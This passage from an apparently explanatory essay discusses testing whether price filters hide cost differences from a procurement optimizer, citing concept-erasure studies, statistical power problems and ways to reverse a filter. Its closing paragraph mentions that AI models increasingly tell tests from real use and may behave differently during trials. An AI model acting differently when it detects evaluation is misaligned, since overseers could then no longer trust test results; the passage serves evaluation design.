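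where x_filtered is the plan the optimizer chooses with filtered prices and x_best is the cheapest plan at fully compliant prices. In the worked example, source C, with the easily mined ore, costs €90 when it complies, and A and B cost €100. The best plan for 1,000 units costs €90,000. With a reference price the optimizer might order from A, at a loss of 11%. With an accurate top-up it orders from C and loses nothing.

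The loss is also 11% if the optimizer orders everything from B, which does only a quarter of what the law requires. So the buyer has to record separately how much of each order goes to sources that don't comply. He will rarely know the fully compliant price of every real source, so it makes sense to begin with simulated price lists, for which he chooses c, k and e. He can then vary the strength of the filter and plot the quality of the designs at each level of leakage, in a curve like the one Akbari and colleagues drew for Obliviator.

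### When the predictors find nothing

A predictor may fail to find information that is still in the data because it is the wrong kind of program. After Simai and colleagues removed race from the representations of one set of tweets, a neural network predicted it with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% expected from guessing. A simple method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3% on the same representations. A buyer who tested the filter with only the neural network would have overestimated how well it worked.

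He may also have too little data. Simai and colleagues ran a statistical test of independence on 20 samples of these filtered tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected a link to race. With 2,000 it detected a link in 4 samples, and with 5,000 it did so in 13. Chance alone would produce about one detection. The problem is worse for enforcement, because there are far fewer than 5,000 countries. If the true correlation between predicted and actual enforcement were 0.25, a test with 60 countries would miss it about half the time.

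He and colleagues note that a linear predictor fitted to the same data as LEACE performs at chance by construction, so this result provides no evidence about new data.

An optimizer may also have more information than the predictors had. Simai and colleagues tested a filter that matches the averages and spread of two groups, using a language model's representations of toxic and harmless prompts. A classifier could tell the two apart 86.8% of the time before filtering and 71.3% afterwards. Someone who knew the formula could reverse the filter, which raised accuracy to 84.9%. If a buyer adds a published 15% surcharge to goods from certain countries, a system with the list of countries can divide by 1.15 to recover the original prices. It can't reverse a reference price this way, because every source has the same number.

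After a failure, the buyer can still usefully report which predictors he tried, how many countries he had, and the smallest planted gap the predictors detected.

### When a predictor succeeds

If a predictor succeeds, the prices contain the signal, but the optimizer may not use it. A fixed solver, such as the small program that ordered the brackets, does not learn from the signal.

To test whether an optimizer that learns is using the signal, the buyer has to change the signal and see whether the optimizer's choices change. He could start with the filtered price lists in which a predictor found the signal, then make a second set by randomly reassigning the remaining price differences among the countries. Prices in the second set would vary as much as before but no longer follow enforcement. He would train one copy of the optimizer on each set, then give both copies a plated hinge for which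 no supplier has quoted a price and let them request a quote from either Lax or Strict first. If the first copy chooses Lax in 70 of 100 trials and the second in about 50, the first is using the signal, though it may not have any concept of law.

If the optimizer is a neural network, the buyer could also change its internal representations. Simai and colleagues used their decoder to change the gender in a representation while changing as little else as possible. A classifier then predicted the new gender more than 99% of the time, and a separate profession classifier lost only 1 to 2.5 points of accuracy. If the buyer found an internal quantity that varies with enforcement, he could change it in the same way and check whether the optimizer orders from different suppliers.

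The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so more capable systems may behave differently during such trials. It would help if the buyer mixed the hinge in with ordinary orders.
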